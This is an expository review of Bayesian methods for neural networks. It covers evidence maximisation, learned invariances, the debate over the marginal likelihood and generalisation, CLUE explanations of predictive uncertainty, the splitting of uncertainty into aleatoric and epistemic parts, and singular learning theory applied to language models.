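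Each gradient step makes the normalised weights slightly larger and weight decay shrinks them, so training settles at a scale where the two effects balance, which depends on the learning rate and the batch size. The scale doesn't change the network's predictions, but it does change their error bars. Suppose the output has a gradient of 1 along some direction in w″, the data give that direction a curvature of 100, and α is 1. The direction then adds 1²/(100 + 1) ≈ 0.0099 to the variance of the prediction. If the weights are ten times as large, the gradient is 0.1 and the curvature is 1, so the direction adds 0.1²/(1 + 1) = 0.005, about half as much, even though the network computes the same function.

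MacKay ran into the same problem when a change from metres to centimetres altered the weights of his robot-arm networks. Antorán and colleagues use the same remedy, giving each normalised group of weights its own constant. In the example, maximising the evidence can then lower α to 0.01 for the larger weights, and the direction again adds 0.1²/(1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.0099. They proved that this cancellation is exact when the constants maximise the evidence.

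They fix the missing peak separately, by replacing the network near its trained weights w̃ with a linear approximation, f(w̃; x) + gᵀ(w − w̃), where g is the gradient that also appears in the formula for error bars. With weight decay, the linear model has exactly one best setting of the weights, so a peak exists again. They alternate between finding this setting and adjusting the constants until both stop changing. This changes the error bars but not the network's own predictions.

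On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 with uncorrected error bars had an average negative log likelihood of 0.570 on test images, which corresponds to a typical probability of 57% for the correct class. Using the peak of the linear model lowered the negative log likelihood to 0.190, a typical probability of 83%, and a simpler way of fitting that model lowered it to 0.112. Using separate constants for each layer lowered it only slightly further, to 0.109. Separate constants made more difference in a network that reconstructs images from incomplete measurements, where they lowered the negative log likelihood from −1.79 to −2.24.

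The linear model also helped networks without normalisation, because practitioners usually stop training before the weights reach a minimum. Training for longer did not solve this problem, and in the experiments the corrected and uncorrected error bars moved further apart as it continued.

### Learning which changes do not matter

A tilted photograph of a shirt still shows a shirt. A network that gives the same answer for the original and the tilted version is invariant to tilting, and can apply what it learns from one picture to many others. Users normally encourage invariance through data augmentation, choosing the transformations by trial and error. They can't choose them by training error, because an invariant network is a restricted version of an unrestricted one and so cannot fit the training data better.

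van der Wilk, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Invariances using the Marginal Likelihood*, showed that the evidence can. Take a function of two inputs whose value does not change when the inputs swap places. Suppose we measure 1.1 at the point (0, 1) and 0.9 at (1, 0), with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. A flexible model treats the two function values as unrelated, while a symmetric model requires them to be equal. In both models, each value has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance one.

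| | Flexible model | Symmetric model |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted values | 1.09 and 0.89 | 0.995 at both points |
| Size of training errors | About 0.01 | About 0.10 |
| Probability density of the first measurement | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Density of the second, given the first | 0.27 | 1.15 |
| Evidence (product of the densities) | 0.058 | 0.251 |

The flexible model's training errors are a tenth as large, but the evidence favours the symmetric model by more than four to one. The difference comes entirely from the second measurement, which the symmetric model can predict from the first, while the flexible model has only its prior. If the second measurement had been −0.9, the symmetric model's confident prediction would have been wrong and its evidence practically zero. An invariance therefore raises the evidence only if what the model learns from some of the training data correctly predicts the rest.

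Van der Wilk and colleagues let a model learn how much invariance it needs by averaging a function's output over randomly transformed copies of each input. A few hyperparameters set the range of the transformations, such as the largest angle of rotation, and evidence maximisation adjusts them along with the model's other hyperparameters. Their method counts each input once, whereas standard augmentation treats the copies as extra data, which can make the posterior overconfident and rules out using the evidence to compare models.

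They tested the idea with Gaussian processes, for which good approximations of the evidence already existed. When they rotated MNIST digits by random angles of up to 90° in either direction, the model recovered the range well, but it underestimated the range when the limit was 180°. On ordinary digits, the test error was 2.15% without learned invariance, 2.08% with rotations only, and 1.35% when the model could also shift, stretch and shear the images. They concluded that stretching and shearing matter more than rotation for these digits.

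Getting this to work in deep networks took longer. *Last Layer Marginal Likelihood for Invariance Learning* (2021) used the evidence of a network's final layer alone, which is much easier to compute. This worked for small networks but failed with more complex architectures. In *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022), Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues extended the Kronecker-factored approximation to networks that average over transformed inputs. They also found a way to compute how the determinant changes with the range of each transformation without using terabytes of memory.

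Their networks started with no learned invariance and could learn invariance to six transformations: horizontal and vertical shifts, rotation, horizontal and vertical scaling, and shearing. On several altered versions of MNIST, a fully connected network learned the right kind of invariance in about the right amount and left the others near zero. On the original digits it also learned some tolerance of shifts, presumably because of how people place digits on a page.

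| CIFAR-10 images | No learned invariance | Augerino | Invariance learned by the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.1 | 79.0 | 84.2 |
| Randomly rotated | 54.2 | 75.4 | 79.5 |
| Randomly scaled | 66.1 | 72.1 | 76.0 |

The table gives the percentage of test images that a residual network classified correctly. Augerino, an earlier method, adds a fixed bonus for larger ranges instead of using the evidence. It is a fairer comparison than the network without learned invariance, since almost any sensible invariance would improve accuracy. On rotated images, the evidence-based network needed a tenth of the data to match the final accuracy of the network without learned invariance.

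The learned ranges partly explain a network's behaviour. They show which changes to an image the network tolerates and by how much, in terms a person can check, and the evidence explains why the training data support that tolerance. But the ranges can only describe the transformations the researchers included. On scaled CIFAR-10 images, some networks learned to tolerate shifts instead of changes of scale. The researchers had scaled both axes of each image together, while their model treated horizontal and vertical scaling as independent. They suspected that shifts were the closest available substitute. Someone who didn't know this would have misidentified how the images varied from the ranges alone.

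### The dispute over evidence and generalisation

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) argued in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that the evidence is the wrong criterion for choosing between trained networks. It measures how probable the training data were under the prior, whereas a user wants to know how well the posterior will predict new data. These two measures can rank models in opposite orders.

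As a simple example, suppose we estimate a quantity whose true value is zero by averaging ten measurements. Each measurement has Gaussian noise with variance one, and the first five and the last five both happen to average exactly zero. Model A gives the quantity a very vague prior, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1,000. Model B gives it a narrow prior centered on the wrong value, with mean one and variance 0.1.

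After ten measurements, model A estimates the quantity at zero and model B estimates it at 0.5, so A predicts new measurements better. Yet the evidence favours B by about 184 to 1, because A's prior is so wide. This preference comes from the first five measurements, which favour B by about 345 to 1. Given those, the last five favour A by about 1.9 to 1.

Lotfi and colleagues therefore propose a conditional evidence. It leaves out the first m − 1 terms of the running score, in which a model predicts each example from the earlier ones:

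log P(D_m, …, D_n | D_1, …, D_(m−1), H)

In the example, starting at the sixth measurement gives the 1.9 to 1 preference for A. The result depends on the order of the data, so in practice users average over many orders. They must also choose m. A larger m provides more data to train the model before scoring begins, but leaves fewer examples to score.

A further experiment showed that an ordinary-looking prior can cause the same reversal. The data came from a sum of sine and cosine waves of nine frequencies, with smaller coefficients at higher frequencies. A model with all nine frequencies predicted better than a model with three once it had about 50 data points, but the smaller model had the higher evidence until there were 297. The larger model predicted the first few points badly because its prior gave all the coefficients a similar expected size. A version with a prior that gave smaller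 expected sizes to the higher-frequency coefficients did well with both few and many points.

In a comparison of 25 convolutional and residual image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks with higher evidence tended to be more accurate when the weight-decay constant was fixed at 100. As the constant fell to 0.1 and then 0.001, the correlation became increasingly negative, although accuracy changed little. The conditional evidence correlated positively with accuracy at all three settings. The main exceptions were the largest convolutional networks, which were accurate but overconfident.

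Part of the problem is that the Laplace approximation measures only one peak of the posterior. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts sin(w), so values of w that differ by 2π give the same prediction. Widening the prior on w adds more equally good peaks, which keeps the true evidence roughly constant, but the Laplace estimate keeps falling because it includes only one of them.

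They also warn about adding hyperparameters to improve the evidence. When they used a small neural network as the prior mean of a Gaussian process and trained it to maximise the evidence, the resulting model overfitted the data and made overconfident predictions elsewhere. Such a prior can put nearly all its probability on the data already seen, like Jaynes's "Sure Thing" hypothesis. They criticise MacKay's advice to look for new models when evidence and generalisation disagree, because it could easily lead to such overfitting. This supports Wolpert's worry about inventing priors after seeing the results.

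The conditional evidence doesn't prevent this either, because maximising it still fits the examples it scores. It is also closer to ordinary validation than to MacKay's method, since computing it involves training on some of the data and testing on the rest.

Supporters of the evidence can answer that Immer and colleagues found their 97% correlation in networks whose constants they had already set using the evidence, layer by layer. Lotfi and colleagues also found a positive correlation when they set the constants this way, but with one constant for the whole network, the correlation was still negative among the convolutional networks. Separate constants had made the same difference to MacKay's robot-arm networks. Lotfi and colleagues accept the result but point out that nobody has a rule for how many constants are enough.

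Immer and colleagues cite theoretical links between the evidence, cross-validation and bounds on the error on new data. Lotfi and colleagues accept the links to such bounds but deny that they justify using the evidence to choose a model. They still recommend the evidence for comparing fixed hypotheses and for learning constraints such as rotational invariance. Their criticism therefore does little to undermine the work on invariances. It is a stronger objection to using the evidence to rank architectures, where a poor prior can reverse the order and the user may not notice.

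### Counting parameters with γ

The effective number of parameters, γ, helps explain why the correlation changed sign. In the Laplace formula, a direction in which the data contribute curvature λ lowers the log evidence by ½ log(1 + λ/α) and adds λ/(λ + α) to γ. Suppose a network has 100,000 such directions, each with λ = 0.1. The table gives their combined effect for the three constants that Lotfi and colleagues used.

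| α | Contribution to γ | Reduction in log evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 50,000 | 35,000 |
| 0.001 | 99,000 | 231,000 |

On 50,000 images, a classifier that guesses at random among ten classes has a log likelihood of about −115,000, and a perfect one has zero. At α = 0.001, a second network with twice as many of these directions would have its log evidence reduced by another 231,000, more than any improvement in fit could offset, so the evidence would rank the networks mainly by size. At α = 100, the further reduction would be only 50, and the fit could determine the ranking.

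In 2020, Maddox and colleagues proposed measuring a deep network's complexity by γ, roughly the number of directions in weight space that the data determine, instead of by the number of weights. A network may have millions of weights, but if the data determine only a few hundred directions, moving the weights along the others hardly affects its predictions on the training data. They found that, among networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly, wider ones tended to have lower γ and lower test error. This helps to explain why adding weights can improve a network that already has enough to fit the training data.

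However, γ depends on α, so its value means little if α is chosen arbitrarily. In networks with normalisation layers, γ can also change when the function does not. Multiplying the weights into a normalised layer by ten divides their curvatures by 100, which lowers γ if α is fixed. Using the evidence to set a separate α for each layer removes this dependence on weight scale too.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

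Software now automates most of this work. A PyTorch library has offered Laplace approximations since 2021, and *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX* (Weber, Mucsányi et al., 2025) introduced a library for JAX, another widely used framework. The first version of the JAX library could handle the full curvature matrix, its diagonal or its largest eigenvalues, but did not yet include a general Kronecker-factored approximation.

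Users of laplax can set the prior and noise level either by maximising the evidence or by directly optimising a measure of predictive quality. Weber and colleagues compared the two methods on noisy points from a sine curve. With linearised predictions, each gave the better likelihood in four of eight comparisons. They say optimising predictive quality often works better, but maximising the evidence takes less computation. One small regression problem isn't enough to show which method to prefer, and the choice of curvature approximation affected the results at least as much as the choice of method.

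Much current research on the Laplace approximation concerns error bars rather than model choice. In *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026) estimate the uncertainty of a prediction by adding the prediction to the training data as if it were a real observation and measuring how the fit, the prior and the curvature change. They write that Gauss–Newton has long been the most popular curvature approximation and that Kronecker factors are attracting increasing attention.

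At Cambridge, astronomers have combined the approximation with nested sampling, a method that Skilling developed for computing the evidence. In *Automatic Laplace Collapsed Sampling* (2026), Lovick, Yallup and Handley use a Gaussian to average over minor unknowns, such as the measurement error of each supernova, and nested sampling for the few quantities they want to infer. They tested the method with up to 25,600 minor unknowns. When each unknown interacts with only a few others, the computation needed for the determinant grows in proportion to the number of unknowns instead of the cube of that number. They also check where the Gaussian assumption fails, and mention Bayesian neural networks as a case where all the parameters may have to be sampled together.

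In *Evidence-Guided Neural Architecture Selection under Uncertainty for Subject-Specific Blood Glucose Forecasting*, Islam, Deighan and colleagues (2026) use the evidence to choose networks that predict blood glucose for people with type 1 diabetes from their recent glucose readings, meals and insulin doses. The researchers cite the finding that the evidence need not agree with performance on new data, so they use it only to decide which networks to test.

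Their procedure sorts candidate architectures into levels of increasing complexity. It ranks those in the simplest level by approximate evidence and makes a shortlist. It then tests the shortlisted networks on separate data, taking account of the uncertainty in their forecasts, and accepts a network only if it meets a standard set in advance. If none does, the procedure moves to the next level.

Islam and colleagues tested this procedure on simulated patients, real patient records and synthetic heart signals. They found that a network could rank highly by the evidence and still fail the forecasting test. This is to be expected, because the evidence only compares models with one another, so the best of several poor forecasters still ranks first. If no shortlisted network passes the test at any level, the procedure outputs that result instead of a recommendation.

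## CLUE: explaining why a network is uncertain about an input

A wide error bar is a reason to distrust a prediction, but it doesn't show what made the network uncertain. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method, developed at Cambridge, to explain this uncertainty. The method changes an uncertain input slightly until the network becomes confident, and presents the change as the explanation. People who saw these changes were better at predicting when the network would be uncertain about other inputs. But many different changes can remove the same uncertainty, and the method does not explain confident errors.

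### Noise in the data and lack of data

A network may be uncertain about a handwritten digit because the writer's 4 looks like a 9. More training examples would not help, because the image is ambiguous. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data. The network may also be uncertain about a 7 with a bar through its stem because it has seen few such sevens. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, and more examples would reduce it. In MacKay's variance formula for regression, 1/β is the aleatoric part and gᵀA⁻¹g is the epistemic part.

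For classification, researchers usually measure uncertainty by entropy, H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c, where p_c is the probability of class c. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. Suppose we sample S networks from the posterior, network s gives the class probabilities p_s, and their average is p̄. Then

H(p̄) = (1/S) Σ_s H(p_s) + I.

H(p̄) is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual networks is the usual estimate of the aleatoric part. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of network. It is zero when all the networks agree and grows as they disagree, so it is used to estimate the epistemic part. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) separated uncertainty about the weights from noise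 in order to choose which examples a network should learn from next.

The table applies the formula to two sampled networks and two classes, with uncertainties in bits.

| First network's probability for class A | Second network's | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The average probability is 0.5 in the first two rows, so a user who saw only the average could not tell them apart. In the first row, both networks find the input ambiguous. In the second, each is fairly confident but they disagree, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. In the third row, both networks are confident, and if the correct answer is class B, a user would get no warning from either kind of uncertainty.

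### Many networks from one

This calculation needs several networks, and sampling them takes a lot of computation. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) showed how to get them from a single network trained with dropout, a common technique that switches off random units at each training step. Users normally turn dropout off before making predictions, but they left it on, passed the same input through the network many times and used the spread of the outputs to estimate the uncertainty.

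They justified this by variational inference, which approximates the posterior by the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, q(w). Finding that member means minimising

−∫ q(w) log P(D | w) dw + KL(q ‖ prior),

where KL measures how far q is from the prior. In their family, a sample of the weights is one fixed set of weights with the connections from randomly chosen units set to zero. If one estimates the integral with a single random choice for each training example, the first term becomes the ordinary training error under dropout. The second term is approximately weight decay. So anyone who has trained a network with dropout and weight decay has already fitted this approximation, much as anyone who uses squared error and weight decay has already found MacKay's most probable weights.

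Gal and Ghahramani tried this on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii. Far beyond the data, the network confidently predicted a senseless value when dropout was off. Turning dropout on still gave a senseless value, but with a large uncertainty.

The main objection is that a posterior should narrow as data accumulate, but the dropout distribution need not. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proved in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that duplicating the whole data set any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged if the dropout rate and weight decay are fixed. Suppose a model's output is a single weight that dropout removes half the time, and every measurement equals 1. With squared error and no weight decay, the best value for the weight is 1, so half the passes give 1 and half give 0, whether there has been one measurement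 or a million. With a weak prior, the correct posterior would be about a thousand times narrower after a million measurements than after one.

Osband and colleagues called their result somewhat contrived, since real data sets do not consist of copies. They also mentioned later work that adjusts the dropout rate to the data but does not guarantee how quickly the approximation improves. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) tested dropout on a model with ten weights, whose posterior has an exact formula. Dropout can produce only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions from such a model. The true function was not among them, so dropout gave it zero probability. The exact posterior had one peak, while the dropout distribution had 1,024, whose positions were determined by which weights were removed and were unrelated to what the data left uncertain.

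Dropout remains popular because, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out, it requires no change to standard training and only a few extra passes at prediction time. The spread of predictions across these passes can be a useful warning sign, but its size depends partly on a dropout rate chosen for other reasons. Antorán and colleagues avoided this problem by using a noisy-gradient sampler, which produced 300 sets of weights for digit images and 100 for each of their other data sets.

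### Searching for a confident neighbour

CLUE stands for Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations. A counterfactual here is a changed version of an input that would have changed the network's output. With images, searching for one by altering the input in whichever direction reduces the uncertainty fastest tends to add speckles that make the network confident but mean nothing to a person.

Antorán and colleagues therefore searched only among inputs that a second model could generate. They used a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, z, and a decoder turns z back into an input. The latent space is the set of all possible values of z. For digits, z has 20 numbers, while the image has 784 pixels. Because the decoder learned from real digits, most of its outputs look like digits.

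For an uncertain input x₀, the method works as follows:

1. Encode x₀ to obtain a starting value of z.
2. Decode z into an input μ(z), and compute the Bayesian network's uncertainty about it.
3. Add a penalty for the distance between μ(z) and x₀.
4. Adjust z to reduce the sum, and return to step 2. The search stops when progress slows, or after 35 rounds.
5. Decode the final z and compare the result with x₀.

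The quantity it minimises is

L(z) = H(y | μ(z)) + λ_x ‖μ(z) − x₀‖₁ + λ_y d_y.

H is the total uncertainty or either part of it, measured as an entropy, or as a standard deviation for regression. The next term adds up the absolute changes to the input, which favours changing a few features over changing many. The last term penalises a change in the prediction, but its weight λ_y was zero in the main experiments. For digits, the weight on input changes, λ_x, was about 0.03. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning ten pixels from black to white adds about 0.3 to L, so the search makes that change only if it lowers the uncertainty by more than that.

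For an image of a digit, the explanation highlights strokes to add or remove. For a table, it lists the features that changed. Showing additions is useful because a missing stroke can make the network uncertain about a digit, and methods that only assign importance to existing pixels cannot show this.

### Tests against a known source of uncertainty

Antorán and colleagues used five data sets. The tasks were to predict law students' academic performance (from four inputs), whether a defendant would reoffend (seven), the quality of red wine (11), whether a credit card customer would default (23), and which digit an image showed (784, one per pixel). The researchers explained roughly the 20% of test inputs that each network was most uncertain about.

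A change to an input that makes the network confident might remove a real ambiguity or merely exploit a quirk of the network. To tell which, the researchers needed to know each input's true uncertainty, which real data do not provide. They trained a generative model on each data set and treated it as the truth. They then trained a new Bayesian network on artificial data drawn from that model and explained the inputs the network was uncertain about. They used the generative model to check whether the changed inputs were less ambiguous or the network's errors on them had fallen.

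The researchers compared CLUE with a single step in the direction that reduces uncertainty fastest, and with U-FIDO, which replaces selected features with a generative model's predictions. One score combined the uncertainty removed with the size of the change. CLUE was clearly best on the digits. On the four tabular data sets, each scored separately for the two kinds of uncertainty, U-FIDO was best in four of the eight comparisons, CLUE in two and the single step in one, and one was a tie. CLUE did better when they measured how plausible the changed input was instead of how close it was to the original. So the latent space is most useful for images, where most arbitrary changes produce nonsense.

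### The user study

The study tested whether people who saw the explanations could predict the network's uncertainty. Participants saw one case the network was uncertain about and one it was certain about, then judged whether it would be certain about a third. The cases came from the law student and reoffending data. Four groups of ten graduate students in machine learning answered 18 questions each, and the groups differed only in how the researchers chose the certain case. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

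| Source of the certain case | All questions | Network certain about the third case | Network uncertain about the third case |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2 | 71.0 | 96.3 |
| Chosen by a person as similar | 62.2 | 38.0 | 92.5 |
| Chosen at random | 61.7 | 31.0 | 100 |
| Single step that reduces uncertainty | 52.8 | 20.9 | 92.5 |

CLUE's advantage comes almost entirely from the cases about which the network was certain. These percentages imply that there were ten such cases and eight uncertain ones, and that people who saw a randomly chosen certain case answered "uncertain" about 83% of the time, compared with 59% in the CLUE group. The bias toward "uncertain" probably came from the design. A participant in a pilot study had matched each test case with a similar uncertain one, so every question suggested "uncertain" as the answer. The CLUE examples helped people see how different a case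 had to be before the network became confident.

This is good evidence that the explanations contain usable information about the network. The researchers found the differences highly significant, but acknowledged that their design might violate an assumption of their statistical tests. The 18 questions are also a narrow sample. Participants did not have to say why the network was uncertain, so someone could have answered correctly by noticing which of the two examples the new case resembled more.

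A smaller study with digits came closer to testing whether CLUE shows why a network is uncertain. Antorán and colleagues removed 520 sevens from the training data, made up of 40 with a bar through the stem and the ones most similar to them. They did the same with fours that had a closed top. They therefore knew which gaps in the data had made the network uncertain, and for a barred seven, a person could see the reason in the image. Five students who were shown only examples marked certain or uncertain labelled 67% of new digits correctly, compared with 88% for five who also saw CLUE's changes, though the groups were very small.

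### Different changes for the same input

The explanation depends on the autoencoder as well as the network. An autoencoder with too little capacity smooths out unusual strokes, so encoding and decoding a digit can make the network confident before the search begins. The highlighted pixels are then the ones the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Antorán and colleagues found that this problem shrank as they gave the autoencoder more capacity. A user can check for it by comparing the network's uncertainty on the original and on the reconstruction.

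Even with a good autoencoder, CLUE can find more than one explanation for the same input. One defendant in the reoffending data was an African-American woman over 45, charged with a felony and with one previous conviction. The network became confident when CLUE changed the charge to a misdemeanour and removed the conviction. It also became confident when CLUE left the charge and conviction alone but changed her sex to male and her age to between 25 and 45. Each change was enough to remove the uncertainty but neither was necessary, so neither result alone shows that the uncertainty was about her criminal record, or about her age and sex. The results also aren't claims about cause and effect in the world, because CLUE makes no causal assumptions.

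Antorán and colleagues could obtain several explanations by starting the search from slightly different points. Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021), in *δ-CLUE*, made this more systematic by starting from many points and keeping z within a distance δ of the original. A 7 that the network was uncertain about could then become either a 7 or a 9 that it classified confidently, and seeing both is more informative than seeing only one. With a larger δ, the results could be more varied and the network more confident about them, but they resembled the original less.

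Many of these searches ended in nearly the same place. In *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021), Ley, Bhatt and Weller changed the objective to also reward differences between the explanations, a method they call ∇-CLUE. It needed fewer explanations to cover the same variety, though the network was slightly more uncertain about them. They also introduced GLAM-CLUE, which learns a single shift in latent space for a whole group, such as all uncertain fours. This took about 0.02 seconds per digit, compared with 4.7 for CLUE. The network classified 98% of the shifted fours as fours, but only 87% of those that CLUE had changed. A shared shift helps summarise what tends to make fours uncertain, but it may miss what is odd about a particular one.

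Ley and colleagues did not repeat the user study, but wrote that ideally more experiments with people would follow. Several explanations give a fuller picture of the uncertainty but take longer to read, so it is unclear whether people would predict the network's behaviour better with five explanations than with one.

CLUE also does not explain confident errors. The researchers ran it only on inputs whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold, and when a network gives 99% probability to the wrong class, the input's uncertainty is well below that threshold. Running the search anyway would not help, because the nearest input the network is confident about is practically the original input.

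### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

The kind of uncertainty determines whether a user should collect more examples or look for a better measurement. Since 2022, several groups have argued that the entropy formula does not reliably separate the two kinds.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, question what the two terms measure. If a coin's probability of landing heads could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, the formula gives a total of 1 bit, of which 0.72 is aleatoric and 0.28 epistemic. If a coin is instead equally likely to have two heads or two tails, the total is again 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic. The observer knows much more about the second coin, yet has higher epistemic uncertainty about it. The 0.72 bits for the first coin is an average over the observer's beliefs, so it partly reflects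 ignorance, and the coin's actual noise may be anywhere between 0 and 1 bit.

Mutual information is still useful as a measure of how much one more observation is expected to reveal. One toss settles everything about the coin with identical faces but reveals little about the other coin. Wimmer and colleagues note that mutual information was first used in machine learning to choose which example to label next, a question close to the one in MacKay's thesis about measurements not yet made. It is a mistake to treat the expected benefit of one more label as a measure of total ignorance.

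An alternative uses variances. For each class, the total uncertainty p̄(1 − p̄) equals the average of p(1 − p) over the networks plus the variance of p between them, which is the epistemic part. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) develops this idea, and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts it on the grounds that it avoids the faults of mutual information. It avoids at least one, because the epistemic part no longer changes when all the probabilities shift by the same amount. But it still ranks the two coins in the same order, with an epistemic part of 0.25 for the coin with identical faces and 0.083 for the unknown one.

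The practical evidence is more damaging. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested 19 methods for estimating uncertainty, mostly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For all twelve methods to which the entropy formula applies, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99, so sorting images by either estimate would give a similar order.

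Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues put this unavoidable correlation at 0.45 at most, using disagreement between human labellers as the true aleatoric uncertainty. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the ordinary uncertainty of a single network and the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal representation is from those of the training images. This suggests that two methods built for different purposes can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. However, the Mahalanobis method had been trained on the same kinds of image corruption, at the same severity, as the test of epistemic uncertainty, and its advantage on that test disappeared when the corruptions became more severe.

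In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) identified a cause in the arithmetic, which limits how much epistemic uncertainty can be measured from a small set of confident networks, however little data they had. Suppose a set of networks gives an average probability of 1% to the less likely of two classes. Two networks disagree most when one gives 0% and the other 2%, which makes only about 12% of the total uncertainty epistemic. With ten networks, the limit rises to 42%, because one can give 10% and the others 0%. With a hundred, one can give 100% and the others 0%, so all the uncertainty can be epistemic. The constraint applies only where the aleatoric estimate is below 1/N bits for N networks, a range that includes confident predictions.

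Large networks tend to be more confident, so the limit affects them more. Christensen and colleagues trained networks with between 4 and 41 million parameters on photographs and digits. The epistemic share of total uncertainty fell as the networks grew, to about 20% in the largest. They also left three classes out of the training data and tested whether the networks could recognise images of those classes as unfamiliar. The aleatoric estimate often did better at this than the epistemic one, which should be better suited to the task. Using more networks raised the epistemic share without clearly making the two estimates more distinct, so the arithmetic can be only part of the problem.

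Training also affects how closely the epistemic estimate tracks the true aleatoric uncertainty. In one comparison in *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), the correlation between them was 0.985 in a pretrained network and 0.312 in a network trained from scratch. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes a model that uses the variance across an ensemble as its epistemic estimate and a separately learned measure of ambiguity as its aleatoric estimate. The epistemic estimate was higher for wrong predictions than for right ones, while the aleatoric estimate was nearly the same for both. Together with the Mahalanobis result, this suggests that the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is sound, but that applying one formula to one set of sampled networks is a poor way to draw it.

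CLUE's explanations of total uncertainty are therefore more reliable than its explanations of the epistemic or aleatoric part alone. A change that lowers the epistemic estimate may have removed an ambiguity in the image, and if so, collecting more examples would not help.

### Dividing the uncertainty among the inputs

Other researchers give each input feature a share of the uncertainty instead of searching for a changed input, often using the Shapley value from game theory. To compute it, one reveals the features to a model one at a time, records how much each changes the result, and averages over every possible order. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues, 2025) applies Shapley values to the width of conformal prediction intervals, which are error bars based on errors on held-out data. The method works with any model and needs no posterior. *A Hierarchy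 of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) applies Shapley values to entropy when a model predicts several related quantities, and also attributes the dependence between those quantities to features.

One way to explain an ensemble's uncertainty is to calculate each feature's contribution to the prediction in each network, then take the variance of those contributions across the networks. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) evaluates explanations of this kind. They can be misleading when contributions cancel. Suppose one network gives two features contributions of +3 and −3, and another gives them +1 and −1. Both networks make the same prediction, so the ensemble has no uncertainty, yet each feature receives a variance of 1. The method misses the cancellation because it ignores the covariance between the two features' contributions.

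*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) takes a simpler approach. It estimates uncertainty from how badly a model reconstructs a patient's data, and explains that estimate by showing the reconstruction error of each feature. CLUE's developers treated reconstruction error as a fault to remove, since it describes the autoencoder. Here the errors explain the estimate faithfully because the estimate is made up of them. But they only show which measurements are unusual, and a patient with typical measurements may still be hard to diagnose.

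Attributing uncertainty to input features may also add little to what attributing the prediction already shows. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) describes a network that corrects gyroscope readings and estimates the noise in its own correction. The gyroscope's y-axis contributed most to both outputs, and the star tracker contributed almost nothing to either. These results show which sensor the network relies on, but not what in that sensor's signal made a particular correction uncertain.

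## Sampling near a trained language model's weights

MacKay's evidence depends on the curvature at the trained weights, but in a neural network some directions in weight space have no curvature. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe derived the correct form of the evidence for such models in his singular learning theory, which generalises MacKay's Occam factor but does not come from Cambridge. Since 2023, researchers have applied the theory to language models by sampling weights close to the trained ones. Most of this work comes from Timaeus, a research organisation, and its collaborators at the University of Melbourne. They have used the samples to mark stages in training, study how parts of a model respond to data, and trace predictions back to training examples.

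### Weights that the data cannot determine

Suppose a model has k weights and the data determine all of them. With n examples, each curvature grows in proportion to n, so the posterior's width in each direction shrinks as 1/√n and the Occam factor as n^(−k/2). This gives a widely used shortcut, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

log P(D | H) ≈ log (best-fit likelihood) − (k/2) log n

Neural networks violate the assumption behind it. If the weight leading out of a hidden unit is zero, the weights leading into the unit have no effect on the output. If two hidden units have the same incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. In both cases, the weights can move some distance without changing the function, and no amount of data will narrow the posterior in that direction. Statisticians call models with such weight settings singular.

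Rao (2026), in *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, measured the error of the BIC estimate in linear models, where the evidence has an exact formula. One model had six weights, but the data could determine only one combination of them. BIC fell below the true log evidence by about 2.5 log n, because it subtracted ½ log n for each of the five directions that the data could not determine. Rao also described the same three-dimensional pattern first with three basis vectors and then with six. The exact log evidences were almost equal, at −297.53 and −297.76, but the BIC values were −293.80 and −301.75.

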